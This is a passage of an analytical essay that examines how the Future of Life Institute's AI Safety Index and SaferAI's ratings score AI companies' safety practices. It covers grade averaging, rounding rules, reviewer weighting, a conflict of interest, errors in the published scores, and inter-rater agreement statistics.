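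It is harder to show that worry lowers the grades. The panel isn't harsh about everything, since it gave Anthropic an A- for both governance and information sharing in July 2025. In the same edition no company got more than a D for existential safety, and the best grade in that domain since then is a D+. These low grades could mean that worried reviewers are strict about what worries them most, or that the companies have no good plans, which is the reviewers' explanation. One way to test this would be to give the same grading sheets to equally qualified experts who are less worried.

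The claim about averaging is correct because a shared outlook is another way reviewers' errors can become correlated.

But grades can only be "too low" compared with some correct standard, and the disagreement is largely about what that standard should be. Russell wants companies to prove that the yearly risk of losing control of AI is below one in a hundred million, which he compares to the requirements for nuclear reactors. He says the companies admit to risks as high as one in three. By that standard, even an F is too high. Someone who thinks companies only need to follow today's best practices would give much higher grades on the same evidence, as would someone who thinks losing control of AI is a fantasy. The reviewers' outlook influences which standard they choose, but a critic still has to argue that they chose the wrong one.

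It would also be hard to recruit a panel that knows the subject and isn't worried about it. Many people study how AI could escape human control because they fear that it will. Many of the others with detailed knowledge work at the companies. Choosing only experts who think the danger is small would bias the panel the other way. The institute could still broaden the panel by inviting people who have judged safety practices in aviation or nuclear power and have no history of taking sides on AI. None of the eleven biographies mentions such a background.

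The panel's strictness affects companies' letter grades more than their ranking. If every reviewer took half a point off every company, the order would stay the same. In a rough check using the July 2026 grades, leaving out existential safety and averaging the other five domain grades raises the top four companies' scores by 0.16 to 0.25 points, which is less than the step from a C to a C+. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, which were almost tied, swap places, and every other company keeps its rank.

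But this defence is weaker at the bottom of the scale, because no company can get less than an F. For existential safety, the Future of Life Institute counted Meta's provisions on loss of control among the constructive attempts, and criticised Mistral's leaders for playing down and sometimes dismissing the risk. Both companies got an F, though a more lenient panel might have given them different grades.

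A shared outlook can also change what reviewers care about, and therefore how they rank the companies. In 2024 reviewers criticised Meta for publishing its model weights, because this lets bad actors remove the safeguards. An expert who thinks that open models make AI safer, by letting more people study them and by spreading power more widely, might have counted the same decision in Meta's favour. A panel that worries about losing control of AI will probably put a lot of weight on alignment research, where it thinks Anthropic is strong. The ranking is therefore much more open to the objection that the reviewers have the wrong priorities than to the objection that they are too strict.

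### When the scorer helped write the framework

SaferAI's clearest conflict of interest involves G42, an AI company based in Abu Dhabi that the AI Safety Index doesn't cover. Stelling and colleagues disclose in two footnotes that SaferAI helped write G42's safety framework. SaferAI then scored that framework at 24%, which put G42 third of twelve, behind Anthropic at 34% and OpenAI at 33%, and ahead of Meta and Google DeepMind.

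SaferAI doesn't explain in the footnotes what it contributed, whether G42 paid for the work, or whether the people who helped G42 also scored it. SaferAI deserves credit for disclosing the connection, but these details would make the disclosure much more useful.

Even honest scoring would probably have favoured G42. The 65 criteria come from a risk-management framework that Siméon Campos, one of the study's authors, had published with others. A company that gets help from SaferAI is likely to write a framework that covers what SaferAI looks for. If the criteria are good, G42's framework is better as a result, but the score still can't show how G42 compares with a company that wrote its framework without such help.

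G42 came third because of its score on risk governance, one of the four parts of the assessment. It scored 38% there, second only to Anthropic, but came fifth or sixth on each of the other three parts. Without governance, it would have been fifth overall. Governance is also probably the easiest part for an outside adviser to improve, because there are plenty of examples to copy from other industries.

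Other fields have stricter rules for cases like this. In the United States, a credit rating agency may not rate a company that it has advised on its structure, assets or activities. Research funders commonly stop reviewers from assessing proposals by their own university or by recent co-authors, however fair those reviewers might be. Under either kind of rule, SaferAI would probably have had to leave G42 out or ask someone else to score it. (Credit rating is hardly a model in every respect, since the companies that issue debt usually pay for their own ratings.)

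Unlike the AI Safety Index, SaferAI publishes its reasoning for every score. An outsider who suspects favouritism can therefore rescore G42's framework and see whether it still comes third.

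## How individual judgements become a letter grade

Outsiders can't rescore the AI Safety Index in this way. However, the Future of Life Institute explains how it combines its reviewers' confidential grades, and readers can check most of the arithmetic using the published scores.

### The calculation

The institute gets from its reviewers' judgements to an overall grade in five steps:

1. Each reviewer gives every company one letter per domain, from A+ to F, and weights the indicators freely.
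2. The institute converts the letters into numbers.
3. For each company, it averages the reviewers' numbers within a domain.
4. It averages the six domain scores, and each domain counts equally.
5. It converts this overall score back into a letter.

The numbers come from the grade-point scale that American universities use:

| A+ | A | A- | B+ | B | B- | C+ | C | C- | D+ | D | D- | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
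| 4.3 | 4.0 | 3.7 | 3.3 | 3.0 | 2.7 | 2.3 | 2.0 | 1.7 | 1.3 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0 |

As a formula, the overall score of company *c* is

$$S_c = \frac{1}{6}\sum_{d=1}^{6}\left(\frac{1}{n_d}\sum_{r=1}^{n_d} g_{rcd}\right)$$

Here $g_{rcd}$ is the number for the letter that reviewer *r* gave company *c* in domain *d*, and $n_d$ is how many reviewers graded that domain. The part in brackets is the domain score. (The formula leaves out the survey penalty of 2024, which the institute dropped in later editions.)

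The Future of Life Institute's 2024 report gives a number for every domain, so anyone can check step 4. Anthropic's six domain scores were 2.67, 2.83, 1.67, 1.57, 2.42 and 1.63, which average to its published overall score of 2.13. The published scores for Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI also match their averages. Zhipu AI's and Meta's are 0.01 to 0.02 too low, slightly more than rounding can explain, but this doesn't change either company's letter grade.

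The institute fixes the domain weights, so a reviewer who thinks existential safety matters far more than information sharing cannot express that in the overall score. An indicator's weight also depends on how many indicators its domain has. Governance has four and Information Sharing has ten, so if reviewers weighted indicators equally within each domain, one governance indicator would count two and a half times as much as one on information sharing.

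Averaging also lets a strength in one domain make up for a weakness in another. In July 2026 Anthropic got a B+ for information sharing and a D+ for existential safety, which average to a C+. Someone who thinks a company is only as safe as its weakest area would use the lowest domain grade instead. Anthropic and OpenAI would then both get a D+, Google DeepMind would get a D, and the other six companies would fail.

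### Rounding down

The institute calls the values on its scale "grade boundaries", but it doesn't explain how it grades a score that falls between two of them. Judging by the published results, it almost certainly always rounds down. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025), a two-page summary of the December 2025 edition, Anthropic got a C+ for a score of 2.67, although that is closer to the boundary for a B- (2.70) than to the one for a C+ (2.30). Alibaba Cloud got a D- for 0.98, when 1.00 would have been a D.

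All 36 domain grades in the 2024 edition fit the same rule. If the Future of Life Institute had rounded to the nearest letter, 15 of them would have been higher and none would have been lower. (Another seven were exactly halfway between two letters.)

The rule made a visible difference in July 2026:

| Company | Score | Published letter | Nearest letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B- |
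| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | D |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D- |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D- |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F |

Six of the nine companies would have received a higher letter grade under ordinary rounding, and only Mistral would have failed. The Future of Life Institute's finding that one company failed in each of the United States, China and Europe therefore depends on the rounding rule.

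Rounding down works like a pass mark, so a company gets a C+ only if the panel's average reaches a C+. But it gives strict reviewers more influence over the letter than generous ones. Suppose six of seven reviewers give a company a B- and the seventh gives it a C+. The average is 2.64, which rounds down to a C+. If six give it a C+ and the seventh gives it a B-, the average is 2.36 and the company still gets a C+.

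### OpenAI's fall from C+ to C

OpenAI scored 2.31 in December 2025 and 2.28 in July 2026. A C+ starts at 2.3, so the fall of 0.03 lowered its grade from C+ to C, and the Future of Life Institute marked the change with a downward arrow on its scorecard. Google DeepMind's score fell by more than twice as much, from 2.08 to 2.01, but its grade stayed at C and it got no arrow.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind also received the same letter grade, so readers of the Axios report couldn't tell that OpenAI scored 0.27 points higher and missed a C+ by 0.02 points.

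Two or three slightly lower grades could account for OpenAI's fall from 2.31 to 2.28. If four reviewers grade every domain, a company's overall score comes from 24 grades. Lowering one of them from a B- to a C+ takes 0.4 points off their total and about 0.017 off the overall score, so two such changes would be enough. With seven reviewers in every domain, it would take three.

The Future of Life Institute is inconsistent about OpenAI's grade. OpenAI has a C on the July 2026 scorecard, but in the paragraph just above it the institute writes "C+, 2.28". The C+ may be left over from the previous edition. The institute also writes that no company exceeds a C- for existential safety, although the best grade in the table is a D+. This is true, but most readers would take it to mean that some company got a C-. The same sentence appears on the institute's web page and in the two-page summary. The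 methodology section also refers to "the eight companies", then lists nine.

None of this affects the scores, but a journalist using the text would report a different grade for OpenAI than one using the table, and only the one using the table would report that the grade had dropped.

### What the domain letters leave out

The July 2026 report has letters for the domains but no numbers. It is possible to work backwards from the letters, but only roughly, because each one stands for a range of scores. These are the ranges for Anthropic:

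| Domain | Letter | Lowest possible score | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment | C+ | 2.3 | 2.7 |
| Current Harms | B- | 2.7 | 3.0 |
| Safety Frameworks | B- | 2.7 | 3.0 |
| Existential Safety | D+ | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| Governance & Accountability | B | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Information Sharing | B+ | 3.3 | 3.7 |
| Average | | 2.55 | 2.90 |

Converting Anthropic's six domain grades from letters to numbers and averaging them gives 2.55, but its published score is 2.66 because the institute averages the domain scores before rounding them. The six letters are consistent with any overall score from 2.55 to just under 2.90, so a reader with only those letters couldn't tell whether the company's overall grade should be a C+ or a B-.

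The loss is often larger for weaker companies, mainly because an F covers any score from 0 to just under 0.7. Z.ai's letters average 0.57, but its published score is 0.88. Alibaba Cloud's letters average 0.68, which would put it ahead of Z.ai, although its published score is 0.01 points lower. Anyone who uses the letters to test the ranking, for example by leaving out a domain, may therefore see these two companies swap places only because of rounding.

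Some of the Future of Life Institute's findings depend on domain scores that it no longer publishes. It says OpenAI leads in Risk Assessment and Anthropic leads in the other five domains. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all have a C+ in Risk Assessment, so OpenAI's lead could be anywhere from a hundredth of a point to nearly 0.4. Anthropic's lead in Existential Safety is similarly unclear, because it and OpenAI both have a D+. The institute could show the size of these leads by publishing the domain scores again, as it did in 2024.

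### Reviewers who skip domains

Not every reviewer grades every domain. In 2024 some preferred to grade only the domains they knew best, and the Future of Life Institute reported that each domain had at least four reviewers. Its descriptions of the grading in July 2025 and July 2026 don't include a minimum number of reviewers.

It is also unclear whether the Future of Life Institute or the reviewers themselves decide which domains each reviewer grades. In its full report for July 2025, the institute wrote that experts "were assigned" domains that matched their expertise, but on the web page for the same edition it wrote that it invited them to score such domains. If reviewers can choose, those with the strongest views on a subject may be the most likely to grade it.

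The fewer reviewers a domain has, the more each of them matters. Here is an invented example, in which four reviewers grade one company in one domain and a more lenient reviewer then replaces the strictest:

| | Original panel | After the replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer 1 | B (3.0) | B (3.0) |
| Reviewer 2 | B- (2.7) | B- (2.7) |
| Reviewer 3 | C+ (2.3) | C+ (2.3) |
| Fourth seat | D (1.0) | B- (2.7) |
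| Domain score | 2.25 | 2.68 |
| Domain letter | C | C+ |

The domain score rises by 0.43, more than a third of a letter grade, although the company hasn't changed anything. Its overall score rises by 0.07, more than twice the amount by which OpenAI fell short of a C+. On a panel of seven, the same replacement would raise the domain score by 0.24 and the overall score by 0.04.

The D in this example may be reasonable. A reviewer could have given it by literally applying the July 2026 scale's row on outside scrutiny, even if colleagues thought the company deserved a B-.

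If the strict reviewer is equally strict with every company, replacing that person raises every company's score in the domain without changing their order. Comparisons between domains are less reliable because different people may have graded them. For example, the institute calls existential safety the industry's weakest domain, but the low scores there could partly be due to stricter graders.

One strict reviewer can't explain the whole gap, though. If three reviewers had given Anthropic a C+ for existential safety, matching its next-lowest domain grade, and a fourth had given it an F, its score would have been 1.73, or a C-. It actually got a D+. A group of stricter reviewers could explain the difference. Statistical methods can estimate how strict each reviewer is and correct for it, but they require the individual grades.

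### Is the step from F to D as big as the step from B to A?

On the index's scale, A and B are one point apart, as are D and F, so a company with an A and an F has the same average as a company with a B and a D.

The step from an F to a D is probably not equal to the step from a B to an A. In the Future of Life Institute's 2024 scale for Risk Assessment, an F meant that a company had not seriously tried to assess risks, and a D meant that its assessments were too weak to gauge them. A B required state-of-the-art testing in every area of risk and some outside assurance. An A required a detailed understanding of all the risks of a company's systems, including how likely they were. A company could probably get from an F to a D with a few months of ordinary testing, but getting from a B to an A might take scientific advances that nobody has made yet.

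If the steps should reflect how much safer the public becomes, the answer is less obvious. Basic tests might catch the worst dangers, which would make the first step the most valuable. But tests that can't gauge a risk might do little except reassure people.

Neighbouring letters are usually 0.3 or 0.4 points apart, but a D- is 0.7 points above an F. A reviewer's choice between an F and a D- therefore affects the score about twice as much as any other choice between neighbouring letters. xAI failed in July 2026 with 0.65. With four reviewers per domain, changing two of its 24 grades from F to D- would have raised its score to 0.71, a passing grade.

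The spacing seems to matter very little to the July 2026 ranking, at least as far as anyone can judge from rounded grades. If each company's six domain letters are arranged from worst to best, Anthropic's worst letter is at least as good as OpenAI's worst, its second-worst is at least as good as OpenAI's second-worst, and so on. The same is true of every other pair of neighbours in the ranking except Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, which come out in reverse order. Any scale that gives more points for better letters would therefore rank the companies in the same order on these letters.

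In December 2025 it mattered more, because xAI finished only just ahead of Meta. The Future of Life Institute gave them identical letters in four of the six domains. The other two were:

| Domain | xAI | Meta | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current Harms | F | D+ | 1.3 in Meta's favour |
| Information Sharing | C | D- | 1.3 in xAI's favour |

The two companies tied on letter grades, and xAI's lead of 0.07 came from the unrounded scores. Meta would have finished ahead if the step from an F to a D+ were worth roughly a third more than the step from a D- to a C. A reader could easily prefer such a scale, because a failing grade for harm to the public is more serious than a poor grade for disclosure. The reviewers may have agreed, but they had no way to express that in the calculation.

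### Do freely chosen weights average out?

The institute lets reviewers choose how much weight to give each indicator so that they can emphasise whatever they consider most critical, which is a good reason. Fixed weights wouldn't be neutral either, since somebody would have to choose them, and equal weights would favour topics with more indicators. Three of the four governance indicators cover whistleblowing, so with equal weights a company's legal structure would count for only a quarter of its governance grade. Reviewers who think it deserves more can give it more weight.

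In 2024 reviewers had even more freedom. The Future of Life Institute told them they could also consider any other information or insights they had, so a grade could partly reflect evidence that wasn't on the sheets. The institute also colour-coded several indicators to show which companies did better or worse. That may have led reviewers to give those indicators more weight, and to compare companies with one another even though they were supposed to use an absolute standard.

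In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute wrote that free weighting "may introduce inconsistencies". A year later, it described an "inherent tension" between letting experts use their discretion and keeping the grading fully consistent across reviewers and domains.

One might hope that the inconsistencies disappear when the institute averages the grades. Suppose that reviewer *r* gives indicator *i* a weight of $w_{ri}$, and that everyone agrees that the company deserves $q_i$ points on that indicator. The average grade from *n* reviewers is then

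$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{r=1}^{n}\sum_i w_{ri}\,q_i = \sum_i \bar{w}_i\,q_i$$

where $\bar{w}_i$ is the average weight that the panel gives the indicator. So averaging doesn't remove the weights. It replaces each reviewer's weights with the panel's average weights, which the institute doesn't publish and which can change whenever the panel does.

Reviewers who agree on the facts can still give different grades if they weight the indicators differently. Suppose a company deserves an A for its legal structure and a D on each of the three whistleblowing indicators. A reviewer who weights all four equally arrives at 1.75 points, or about a C-. A reviewer who gives legal structure half the weight arrives at 2.5, between a C+ and a B-. If the panel has equal numbers of both, the company gets about a C, which neither kind of reviewer thinks it deserves.

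The weights matter most for companies with uneven performance. A company with a C on every indicator gets a C from every reviewer, whatever the weights. In July 2026, reviewers found Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable but criticised Meta for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, a contract that stops someone from speaking badly of the company. Meta's D+ for governance must depend heavily on how much weight each reviewer gave to the policy and to the company's conduct.

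Averaging reduces the effect of reviewers' personal quirks. If reviewers' weights vary at random around some sensible standard, the average of four reviewers' weights is typically half as far from that standard as a single reviewer's, and the average of seven is a little over a third as far. But averaging can't correct an emphasis that most of the panel shares.

The argument also assumes that each reviewer uses the same weights for every company, and the indicator on military use gives some reason to doubt this. By 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had reversed earlier bans on military use, and xAI and Mistral were seeking defence work. Yet the Future of Life Institute reports that reviewers explicitly weighed military use only for Anthropic, and that one reviewer criticised the company for "questionable military engagements".

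Reviewers may have marked the other companies down for military use without saying so, since written justifications were optional. Anthropic's case was also unusually serious because of its reported link to a strike on a school in Minab, Iran, though it still got the best grade in the domain, a B-. But if reviewers counted military use only against Anthropic, they held it to a stricter standard than its competitors. The institute could check by asking reviewers to write down rough weights before they read about any company, and to explain any grade that departs from those weights.

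## Scoring each criterion separately: SaferAI's ratings

SaferAI gives its scorers much less freedom to weight the criteria, because each of the 65 has a fixed weight. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies on every criterion, for a total of 780 scores. They published more than 100,000 words of reasoning and suggestions for improvement, or about 130 words per score.

### The criteria and their weights

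The criteria come from risk management in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. They fall into four dimensions, and each dimension counts for a quarter of the overall score:

| Dimension | Criteria | What a framework should contain |
|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 9 | How the company finds known and unknown risks, and how each could lead to harm |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 15 | The most risk the company will accept, and the thresholds that trigger safeguards |
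| Risk treatment | 21 | Security, safeguards against misuse, and checks that they keep working |
| Risk governance | 20 | Who makes decisions, who can challenge them and who audits them |

Individual criteria carry very different weights. Covering the main risks in the research literature counts for 5% of the overall score, while promising not to interfere with what outside testers report counts for less than 0.2%. All twelve companies scored zero on that promise, but a perfect score would add only about a fifth of a point. Anyone who worries that companies will suppress bad test results would give it much more weight.

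Stelling and colleagues set the weights by their own assessment of what matters, the same kind of judgement each reviewer makes in the AI Safety Index. But they used the same weights for every company and published them, so a reader who disagrees can put in other weights and recalculate the scores.

Each criterion has a checklist, and the scorer gives one of seven percentages for how well the framework meets it:

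| Score | Coverage in the framework |
|---|---|
| 0% | None |
| 10% | A bare mention with almost no detail |
| 25% | Partial, with sparse detail |
| 50% | Moderate, with important gaps |
| 75% | Substantial detail, with minor gaps |
| 90% | Comprehensive, including unusual cases |
| 100% | The highest possible standard |

The steps are smaller at the two ends because the researchers thought that distinguishing a company that says nothing from one that barely mentions a topic takes more precision than distinguishing two middling answers. *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management* describes SaferAI's earlier ratings, which used grades out of 5. Only one of the 780 scores is 100%. Anthropic got it for how often it tests its models, because it commits to testing both at fixed intervals and after set increases in computing power.

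A few checklists cap a framework's score if it lacks a particular item. But most criteria have no formula for converting the checklist into a percentage, so the scorer has to decide how much a missing item matters.

### One criterion, two companies

Criterion 2.1.1.1 is whether a company has set a risk tolerance, meaning the most risk it will accept, for each kind of risk. The tolerance doesn't have to include numbers, since a company can describe a scenario instead. Meta and Google DeepMind got very different scores:

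| | Meta | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
| Main evidence | A list of catastrophic outcomes to prevent for each kind of risk, such as widespread economic damage from large-scale fraud | Thresholds that correspond to a "heightened risk of severe harm", with no definition of these terms |
| Score | 75% | 10% |

Google DeepMind also wrote that it had no explicit criteria for accepting risks from misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developers didn't intend.

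Meta clearly deserves the higher score, because a reader can at least tell which outcomes it considers unacceptable. But 75% is debatable, because a tolerance is an amount of risk and Meta doesn't give the probability at which one of these outcomes would become unacceptable. SaferAI covers probabilities under a separate criterion, where Meta got 10%, so SaferAI may have been right to ignore them here. Still, a stricter scorer could have given Meta 50%, the same as xAI. xAI lost marks because it set no tolerance for losing control of AI, but it did set a numerical threshold for misuse of more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. A scorer who cared more about precision than coverage might have put xAI ahead of Meta.

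The criterion's share of the overall score comes from multiplying the weights at each level:

$$0.25 \times 0.35 \times 0.80 \times \tfrac{1}{3} \approx 0.023$$

The 65-point difference between the two companies therefore amounts to about 1.5 points in the overall score. That is more than Meta's lead over Google DeepMind in the main results, 21% to 20%.

### Firm promises and outside checks

SaferAI gives a company a lower score for writing that it "may" do something than for writing that it will. Frameworks are partly meant to let outsiders see in advance how a company will handle a danger, and nobody can show that a company broke a promise to consider something. Google DeepMind, for example, previously wrote that it would update its safety case, a structured argument that a model is safe enough, through further testing and changes to its threat models. In the next version of its framework,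 it wrote that safety cases "may be updated if deemed necessary", and SaferAI lowered the company's score for monitoring safeguards.

This rule suits a rating of commitments, because a company that can drop a safeguard whenever it likes hasn't committed to much. But "may" can be more honest than "will", since nobody yet knows which safeguards will work best on future models. California's fines for violating a published framework also give companies a legal reason to avoid firm language.

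Outside checks can sometimes make up for a weaker description of a company's own measures. For security, SaferAI scores how precisely a company describes its measures and how well it shows that they are strong enough, then combines the two with weights of 60% and 40%. It separately scores whether outsiders verify the measures, and uses whichever result is higher. Anthropic got 50% for its description and 25% for its proof, which makes 40%. It got 25% for outside verification, so its security score stayed at 40%. (The appendix prints the first weight as 35%, but only 60% reproduces the published scores.)

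The idea is sensible, because a company shouldn't have to publish every detail of its defences if a competent outsider has confirmed that they work. But under this rule, outside verification raises a company's score only if it rates higher than the company's own account. Anthropic would have got the same 40% without any outside verification. SaferAI uses the same rule for safeguards against misuse, and the two verification criteria, out of 65 criteria in total, had no effect on any company's score.

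### The results

Stelling and colleagues give these scores in their main results:

| Company | Overall | Governance | Treatment | Analysis and evaluation | Identification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | 41% | 21% | 26% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | 38% | 28% | 32% |
| G42 | 24% | 38% | 24% | 18% | 17% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | 20% | 27% | 23% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 11% | 27% | 21% | 22% |
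| Microsoft | 18% | 24% | 28% | 13% | 7% |
| Amazon | 18% | 22% | 23% | 16% | 11% |
| xAI | 16% | 16% | 5% | 21% | 22% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 23% | 14% | 11% | 14% |
| Magic | 11% | 10% | 8% | 14% | 12% |
| Naver | 10% | 17% | 8% | 7% | 7% |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% | 12% | 5% | 7% |
| Median | 18% | 20% | 21% | 17% | 16% |
| Best of every peer | 51% | 75% | 54% | 28% | 47% |

(SaferAI helped write G42's framework.)

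The researchers call their criteria an aspirational benchmark and think low scores may be natural in such a young field, so 34% isn't the clear fail it would be on an exam. But some of the gaps are hard to excuse. No company scored more than 10% for looking for risks that nobody has thought of yet. Nine of the twelve scored 10% or less for building a culture in which employees take risk seriously, which is not mainly a technical problem.

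The last row shows an imaginary company that copies the best practice of any peer on every criterion. It would score 51%, nearly three times the median. Stelling and colleagues use this to argue that companies could do much better now, because at least one company has already made each of these commitments.

The 28% for analysis and evaluation in that row looks wrong. It equals OpenAI's score, which would mean that no company beat OpenAI on any criterion in that dimension, but Meta scored higher on risk tolerance. Combining the best scores in the appendix gives about 39%, which would raise the overall figure from 51% to about 54%.

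The mistake affects one of the paper's interpretations. In analysis and evaluation, the published gap between the median and the best of every peer is 11 points, and the researchers suggest that good methods may not exist yet. The corrected gap is about 22 points, still the smallest of the four, so the suggestion still holds, but companies have more to learn from one another than the published figure implies.

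*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) also suggests that some risk modeling methods are missing. It draws on a workshop with 22 experts to set out open questions about how to model the risks of advanced AI. Two of SaferAI's raters, Malcolm Murray and Henry Papadatos, co-wrote it. SaferAI expects companies to publish risk models for every kind of risk they identify, so it is partly scoring them on something its own researchers are still working out.

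It is also unclear whether one company could carry out everything its peers have promised. On 24 of the 65 criteria, the highest score went to a company outside the five that SaferAI treats as leading in model capabilities. Smaller developers may have good ideas that the leaders should copy. But ambitious promises are easier to make for a company whose models are unlikely to become dangerous enough that it would have to keep them.

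### Reviewed scores are not independent scores

One researcher scored the first three dimensions, another scored governance, and two colleagues reviewed the results. This keeps the standard consistent across companies, because the same person decides what counts as a 50% for Anthropic and for Naver. When a company changed its framework during the study, the team rescored the affected criteria and rechecked the other companies' scores.

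But the process doesn't produce a second set of scores to compare with the first. A reviewer who sees a score of 25% with a quotation and a reasonable explanation will probably accept it, even if they would have given 50% without seeing the first score. The team then resolved most of the remaining differences through discussion, so the final table could look the same whether the reviewers initially disagreed with one in twenty scores or with half of them.

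To measure agreement, SaferAI would need at least two people to score the same criteria independently, and it would have to keep their separate scores. A random sample of 78 of the 780 scores would be enough. The extra work would be manageable, and the team could still discuss and revise the scores afterwards.

Splitting the dimensions between two researchers also makes the high governance scores hard to interpret. Governance accounts for less than a third of all the scores in the appendix, but for ten of the sixteen that are 90% or higher. Its criteria may be easier to meet, since one of them requires only language that shows a strong commitment to managing risk. But the second researcher, who scored governance, may also have been more generous. Because the two researchers didn't score any of the same criteria, there is no way to separate these explanations.

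Anthropic comes first overall because of its 14-point lead in governance. Across the three dimensions that the first researcher scored, OpenAI averages 33% and Anthropic 29%. If governance counted for less than about 19% of the total instead of 25%, OpenAI would come first.

### Checking the scores

Because SaferAI publishes its reasoning, someone who thinks it rated Google DeepMind unfairly can look up the company's 10% score for risk tolerance, read the quotations, decide that the score should be 25%, and calculate that this change would add about a third of a point to the overall score.

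Readers can also find mistakes. G42's score for internal audit is 50% in the appendix table, but 25% and 10% in different parts of the discussion. OpenAI leads in risk analysis and evaluation in the main results, while Meta leads in the appendix. Anthropic's overall score is 34% in one table and 35% in the other. The appendix totals for Anthropic and Meta match the 35% and 22% in MLex's *AI companies’ risk-management regimes are largely inadequate, reports find* (2025), so the paper may mix scores from different rounds of revision. Most of these differences are small, but anyone who wants to challenge G42's audit score must first work out which figure is correct. The AI Safety Index could contain similar mistakes in its individual grades, but readers couldn't find them.

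Even without mistakes, reasonable people can give different scores. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that the boundary between "partially addressed" (25%) and "moderately addressed" (50%) isn't always sharp. This matters more than it might seem, because moving across that boundary doubles a score. In risk identification, Anthropic got 25% on four of the nine criteria and OpenAI got 25% on two. Suppose a more lenient scorer gave 50% in all six cases:

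| | Published score for risk identification | With the lenient scorer |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 39% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 38% |

OpenAI's lead in the dimension disappears, and Anthropic's overall score rises by about 3 points. The scorer was equally lenient with both companies, but Anthropic gained twice as much because more of its scores were at that boundary.

The ratings also measure whether a framework contains a process, not how good that process is. A company can score well for defining thresholds so high that a dangerous model would never reach them, or for hiring auditors who don't know enough to find problems.

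SaferAI's definitions of its percentages obscure this limit. A score of 50% is supposed to require "evidence of partial implementation", and at 100% "implementation is exemplary". But a scorer who reads only the framework can see what a company plans or says it does, not whether it does it. Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) repeats SaferAI's wording, saying that 100% means a company implemented its measures in an exemplary way. SaferAI could avoid the confusion by defining every level by how specific and firm the commitment is.

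A score also goes out of date when a company replaces its framework. Anthropic's 34% is for version 2.2 of its responsible scaling policy, from May 2025. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic released version 3.0 on 24 February 2026 and no longer promises to pause on its own if its safeguards fall short. SaferAI gave Anthropic 50% on the criterion about pausing. If the new version scored zero on that criterion and the other scores stayed the same, Anthropic's total would drop by about 1.6 percentage points and fall below OpenAI's.

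## What agreement among graders means and how to measure it

If SaferAI had given Anthropic's framework to a different researcher, or the Future of Life Institute had recruited seven other experts, the marks would probably have changed somewhat. The size of the change depends on how closely graders agree. There are several ways to measure agreement, and the same grades can show high agreement by one measure and low agreement by another.

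### Agreement, reliability and correctness

Suppose two reviewers grade four companies:

| | Company 1 | Company 2 | Company 3 | Company 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer 1 | A | B | C | D |
| Reviewer 2 | B | C | D | F |

The two reviewers never give a company the same letter, but they rank the companies in the same order because Reviewer 2 is always one letter stricter. Readers can therefore rely on either reviewer to learn which company is best, but not to learn whether Company 4 deserves to pass.

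Agreement is how closely the graders' marks match. Reliability is the share of the variation in marks that reflects differences between the companies rather than between the graders. Here, agreement is poor but reliability is high. Agreement can also be high when reliability is low. If both reviewers gave all four companies an F, they would agree perfectly, but nobody could use their grades to tell the companies apart.

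Graders can also agree and be wrong. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, give the example of two committees that choose research papers by counting their references. The committees would always make the same bad decisions.

To check whether grades are correct, someone has to compare them with something other than grades. Cortes and Lawrence tried this for papers submitted in 2014 to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, by comparing reviewers' scores with the papers' later citation counts. They found a correlation among rejected papers but none among accepted ones, so the reviewers seem to have been better at recognising weak papers than at picking out the best. A similar check is hard to devise for AI companies because the disasters they are trying to prevent are rare and may never happen.

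### Measuring the same grades in different ways

Percentage agreement is the share of cases in which two graders give the same mark. For the two reviewers above, it is 0%. The measure is easy to understand, but it treats an A and a B as just as far apart as an A and an F, and it doesn't correct for matches that happen by chance.

Cohen's kappa corrects for luck:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

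Here $P_o$ is the observed agreement and $P_e$ is the agreement expected if each grader assigned the same set of letters at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. In the example, each reviewer's four grades include one B, one C and one D, so the probability that they match by chance on a given company is 3 × ¼ × ¼, or about 0.19. Kappa is then (0 − 0.19) / (1 − 0.19), or about −0.23.

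This basic form of kappa counts a near miss as a full disagreement, but weighted versions give it partial credit. *PrivDev* (2026), a paper on software privacy, uses a common rule in which the credit is 1 minus the square of the distance between two marks, measured as a fraction of the whole scale. If the grades are A, B, C, D and F, an A and a B are a quarter of the scale apart and get 94% credit, while an A and an F get none.

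Krippendorff's alpha also takes distance into account. With the letters converted to points (A = 4, B = 3, C = 2, D = 1, F = 0), it is

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

where $D_o$ is the average squared distance between grades that different reviewers gave the same company, and $D_e$ is the average squared distance between any two grades in the whole set. In the example $D_o$ is 1 and $D_e$ is 3.43, so alpha is 0.71. Alpha works for any number of graders and still works when some grades are missing, which would suit a panel whose members skip domains.

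The intraclass correlation, or ICC, measures reliability directly. It divides the variance of the grades into a part due to the companies ($\sigma_c^2$), a part due to reviewers' severity ($\sigma_s^2$) and a remainder ($\sigma_e^2$), which covers everything else, such as a reviewer's particular view of one company. For the average of *n* reviewers,

$$\text{ICC}_n = \frac{\sigma_c^2}{\sigma_c^2 + (\sigma_s^2 + \sigma_e^2)/n}$$

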